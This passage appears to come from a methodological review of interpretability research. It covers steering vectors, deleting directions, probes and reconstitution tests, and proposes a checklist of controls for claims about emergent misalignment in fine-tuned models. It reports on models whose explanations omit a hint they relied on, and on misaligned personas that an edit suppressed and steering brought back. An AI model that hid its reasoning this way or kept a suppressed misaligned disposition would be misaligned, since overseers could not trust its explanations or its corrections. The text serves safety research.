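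Researchers can also remove the part that a direction shares with a neighbouring direction and test what remains. When Xu and Sun steered strongly along the direction that separates the frameworks, they recovered between a quarter and four-tenths of the effect of prompting without too much loss of quality. A random direction of similar length recovered at most an eighth. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf removed the overlap with the assistant direction, and his projection still prevented misalignment, but he did not test other neighbours.

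Scrambled labels can reveal a problem that random directions do not. In *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. This hint made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option, but their explanations rarely mentioned the hint. To test whether the explanations still depended on it, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that encoded which option the expert had named, and intervened on that direction while the model explained its answer.

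In one model, intervening on the direction fitted to the real labels had more effect than the same intervention on a matched random direction, in all three seeds. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, leaving only 24% to 39% specific to the real direction. The true share may be higher, because a scrambled-label direction can still overlap with the real one, as it did in Luo and colleagues' experiments. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the explanations' use of the hint is "not established", since the model might use the hint through a pathway that the experiment didn't test.

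### Different vectors can have the same effect

Even a direction that beats its neighbours may not be the only one that works. A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence leaves only one possible value for it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors fail this test. For a small push of strength α along v, the model's output scores change by approximately

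αJv

where J is a matrix that describes how sensitive the scores are to each entry of the residual stream. If n is a vector with no effect on the output, then Jn = 0 and J(v + n) = Jv. Steering with v + n therefore does the same as steering with v, and the model's behaviour can't show which of them represents the concept.

The proof relies on this approximation, and J also changes from prompt to prompt. A vector that has no effect on one prompt may affect another, so the two steering vectors are indistinguishable on all prompts only if n has no effect on any of them.

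Venkatesh and Kurapath tested steering vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the trait scores by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They also compared steering vectors found by two different methods. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations for every trait.

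These experiments are less conclusive than they look. The added vectors had length one, so they would barely have changed the direction of a much longer steering vector. And if two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 have nearly the same effect on sentiment, that may be because neither has much effect.

But beating random controls supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose steering along v works, steering along a perpendicular vector r of the same length does nothing, and the effects roughly add. Then v + r works as well as v, although its cosine with v is only 0.71. So the more clearly a direction outperforms random ones, the more certain it is that many other vectors would steer the model equally well.

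Such vectors aren't interchangeable when researchers delete them. Take v and r to have length one, and suppose that the model's activations vary along v but not along r. Projecting out v removes this variation completely. Projecting out (v + r)/√2 turns an activation of av into

(a/2)v − (a/2)r

which leaves half of the component along v and adds a new component along r. A vector can therefore be good for steering and poor for deletion. This may help to explain why the "evil" vector that Drake and Eberstadt built caused misalignment in every model they added it to, while deleting it from their medical model didn't help. The vector overlaps only modestly with their own persona direction.

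Raj's steering vectors clearly beat all their controls, but Raj notes that these results don't imply that a vector is the unique representation of the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues recommend describing the whole set of explanations that the evidence can't separate. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, deleting directions can separate vectors that steering can't.

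### Deleting a direction may leave the information behind

Researchers often train a probe to read some information from a layer, delete the probe's direction, and measure how much the model's performance drops. They take a large drop as evidence that the model needs the information, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang points out in *Refit the Probe* that neither conclusion follows if the layer still contains the information after the deletion.

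Suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no answer y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second copy. If the rest of the model uses the first copy, its performance collapses even though y is still available. Its performance doesn't change if it uses the second copy instead, even though it needs y.

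Jiang trained new probes after deleting one direction from small models. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. On the bracket-depth task, deleting one direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by close to a third, but a new probe still recovered the depth perfectly. On Parity and a related task, a single deletion reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, while the repeated deletions described earlier removed more than three-quarters of the models' above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases. The small effect of a single deletion therefore doesn't show that the models didn't need the information.

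Repeated deletion isn't conclusive either, because it removes only what a linear probe can detect. In one training run on Parity, a new probe was close to chance after 23 deletions, but the model still solved the task. The model may have stored the answer in a form that the probe couldn't detect.

The problem is smaller for a direction computed as the difference between two averages, like Drake and Eberstadt's. In the example with two copies, this difference points along (1, 1), and deleting it removes both copies. In general, deleting it makes the two averages equal. A logistic-regression probe like Jiang's can then do no better on those activations than always predicting how common each class is.

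However, this guarantee covers only the activations researchers used to compute the averages. The weights change during training, and later layers may reconstruct the distinction from other information. Researchers could check for this by fitting new probes during training to separate misaligned answers from aligned ones. If misalignment persists and a new probe succeeds, the model may be using another copy of the information. If misalignment disappears but the new probe still succeeds, training depended on that particular direction, even though the information remained available.

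### Removal and suppression

A model that has stopped showing a bad behaviour may still be capable of it. Nadaf developed a reconstitution test, which measures how much steering it takes to bring the behaviour back.

He applied it to an edited version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that had never been misaligned. In each of layers 18, 24 and 30, two matrices W write into the residual stream. He replaced each of them with

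W′ = (I − UUᵀ)W

where the columns of U span the persona directions from those layers. These six matrices could then no longer write along the persona directions. He steered the original and edited models toward the persona at five strengths, or doses, from 0 to 0.30 times the typical length of an activation. On 75 questions, he measured the margin between misaligned and aligned answers. The onset dose is the lowest one at which this margin rises by more than 4 from its unsteered level.

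If the edit had removed the disposition, the edited model should have needed a higher dose or responded more weakly.

| Model | Direction added | Onset dose | Rise in margin per unit of dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Persona | 0.15 | 62.9 |
| Edited | Persona | 0.15 | 76.4 |
| Edited | Persona, extracted again after the edit | 0.15 | 76.1 |
| Edited | Random | Not reached | 1.1 |

The edited model misbehaved at the same dose as the original and responded about 21% more strongly (95% confidence interval 12% to 37%). By this test, the edit had at most suppressed the persona.

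When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of what he found lay inside the subspace he had cleared. According to the appendix, this figure describes what remains readable in the activations. The model's other 45 layers could still write along the same directions. The paper's abstract says the structure "re-formed", but it could not have grown back because the model was not trained after the edit.

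Steering adds the persona component directly to the residual stream, bypassing the edited matrices, so any model whose later layers still respond to that component should misbehave at about the same dose. This also makes the steering result less surprising than it first appears. The test shows that the response to the component survived the edit. It doesn't show a misaligned model relapsing, and no judge scored any answers from the edited model.

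Suppressed behaviour might also return in response to a particular prompt. Nadaf tested one such prompt on the edited model without steering, but the paper is inconsistent about the result. The margin crossed the onset threshold according to the main text but not according to the appendix.

It would be better to run the reconstitution test on the model he trained with the projection on. If that model needed a higher dose than the original model, training would have made it more resistant to the persona. If it needed the same dose, it might just not have learned to move toward the persona by itself. Researchers could then continue training both models on bad data without the projection to see which became misaligned first.

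### What ordinary training does

Intervening during training changes the process that researchers want to explain. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's longer runs, misalignment returned even though the penalised latents stayed suppressed. Ordinary training may still use those latents, with misalignment developing through another mechanism only when they are suppressed.

If blocking a mechanism eliminates the behaviour of interest, the mechanism was necessary for that behaviour, but it may be necessary for every other behaviour too. Nadaf's model, for example, lost the narrow behaviour along with the broad misalignment.

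Evidence from untreated runs is therefore also necessary. Drake and Eberstadt say that training "recruits" the persona only if it causes more misalignment than harmless control data does, and if both the activations and the weight update move toward the persona relative to that control. In one set of measurements, the cosine between the change in activations and the persona direction was +0.17 for a rank-1 LoRA and −0.10 for full fine-tuning, which caused almost no misalignment. With an independent probe, the cosine was negative for all fine-tuned versions of the instruct model, but still lowest for full fine-tuning. The finding that full fine-tuning has the lowest cosine therefore seems more reliable than the claim that LoRA moves the model toward the persona in absolute terms.

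Nadaf compared three published models that had become misaligned through training on medical, financial and sports advice. Their activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random LoRAs. This suggests that different kinds of bad data have a common effect, but Nadaf measured the models' similarity to each other, not to the persona subspace.

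For a stronger test, researchers could follow untreated runs over time and check whether movement along the direction comes before misalignment, and whether seeds with more movement become more misaligned. They could then undo only that movement in the finished models. The published ablations approximate this last step. Deleting the model's own direction removed about half of the misalignment in Drake and Eberstadt's medical model, and deleting the persona subspace removed about a third in Nadaf's model. These directions probably account for some of the behaviour after ordinary training, but there is no good evidence that they account for all of it.

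### A proposed checklist

The checklist below is a proposal, not an established standard. Published papers already use each of its criteria, though rarely all of them together.

| Criterion | Problem it guards against | Papers that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Matched controls of at least two kinds | One control is too easy to beat | Luo and colleagues; Lee and colleagues |
| Equal performance on the narrow task | The model has only learned less | Nadaf, who set a limit in advance |
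| Several random draws and training seeds | Luck | Luo and colleagues for draws; Drake and Eberstadt for seeds |
| Separate data for selection and testing | The direction fits the test questions | Lee and colleagues; Eftekharizadeh |
| A dose curve | The effect appears only at one strength | Nadaf |
| Both signs | Any push has the same effect | Luo and colleagues |
| A rival method | A simpler treatment works as well | Drake and Eberstadt; Xu and Sun |
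| A stated scope | Readers apply the result too widely | Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* |

If the claim is about a specific concept, one of the two controls should target a neighbouring concept. A claim about ordinary training also needs measurements from runs without the intervention.

Testing a vector with both signs is simplest in a model that has finished training. When Luo and colleagues reversed their vector, its average effect went from 4.23 to −3.90. During training, the weights may compensate and reverse the effect, so researchers should state beforehand what effect each sign should have if their explanation is right.

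Besides disclosing scope, Lin and Liu want authors to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a dedicated section on such assumptions, and seven contained no test or sensitivity analysis that could have counted against their claims. They chose the papers deliberately, so these figures don't show how common the problem is. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal such a section.

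### Three studies against the checklist

The table applies the checklist to two of the training experiments described earlier and to the one successful latent in the study of memorised personal data.

| Criterion | Drake and Eberstadt, persona deletion | Nadaf, persona projection | Lee and colleagues, latent for names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of matched control | No, random directions only | Partly: a random subspace, and a version without the assistant overlap | Yes |
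| Equal narrow performance | Nearly, in the one seed reported | No, the narrow behaviour disappeared | Not applicable, but general ability was unchanged |
| Several draws and seeds | Three seeds, number of draws unclear | Three seeds, one draw | 23 draws, one trained model |
| Separate selection data | No, the same eight questions | Yes, extracted before fine-tuning | Yes, different patients |
| Dose curve | Two strengths, in the steering experiments | Ten strengths, in an unmodified model | Strength varied for another latent |
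| Both signs | Yes, but adding the direction worked only in finished models | Yes, though only removal was tested in training | Suppression only in the main tests |
| Rival method | Yes, inoculation | No direct comparison | None in the main tests |
| Stated scope | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three studies support the claim that the chosen direction or latent matters, although neither training experiment used a control matched for usage. Drake and Eberstadt have better evidence that deletion did more than weaken learning, while Nadaf has better evidence that the direction didn't merely fit the test questions. Nadaf's projection also passed a check against one neighbouring concept. A projection experiment that combined these strengths and added a usage-matched control would be much more convincing than either experiment.

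Lee and colleagues' latent has the strictest controls, but they only suppressed it in a finished model, so their results are not evidence about training. BLOCK-EM also does well on several criteria, including narrow performance and comparison with a rival method, but its random latents may have exerted almost no pressure during training.

### Whether strict standards are worth the cost

The most practical objection to such a checklist is the number of training runs it requires. Training an untreated arm, a target arm, two control arms and a rival method with three seeds each takes 15 runs. Testing the target and one control at two more strengths, with one seed each, brings the total to 19. A simple comparison of one treated and one untreated model takes two. The compute needed for each run depends heavily on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt could train a LoRA on their 32-billion-parameter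 model with a single desktop-class GPU, but needed eight data-centre GPUs to fine-tune it fully.

Strict standards can also reject real effects. If a real effect has a 90% chance of passing each of eight independent tests, it has only a 43% chance of passing all of them. Luo and colleagues' audit had this problem because it required a vector to pass every test. Their sycophancy vector failed, partly on a test whose ability to detect real effects they had not measured. Vectors that switched the model's output from English to French later passed every test in both models they tried, which showed that the standard was achievable. They treat a failure as a lack of evidence for specificity, not as evidence against it. The checklist is therefore more useful when each test's result is reported separately than when the results are combined into a single pass or fail.

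A deeper objection is that a method that works needs no explanation. Joshi and colleagues describe a movement toward "pragmatic interpretability", whose supporters prefer improving measurable results to explaining a model's behaviour. On this view, if deleting a direction makes models safer, it doesn't matter whether the direction is a persona.

A random control is mostly unnecessary for showing that an intervention is useful. A developer choosing between persona deletion and inoculation doesn't need a random arm, although including one can save work. If a random vector works equally well, nobody needs to search for the persona.

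The explanation matters when people use it to predict what will happen under new conditions. Someone who believes that misalignment works through a persona might expect steering away from that persona to help with any bad data, but in the medical experiments this made the models worse. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue, in reply to the pragmatic view, that causal analysis helps specify when success on a measured proxy should carry over to new conditions. Direct tests can provide some of the same reassurance, but only for the conditions researchers think to test.

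Researchers who compare an intervention only with no treatment and with rival methods can still recommend it if they describe the persona as the idea behind the method rather than as the reason it works.
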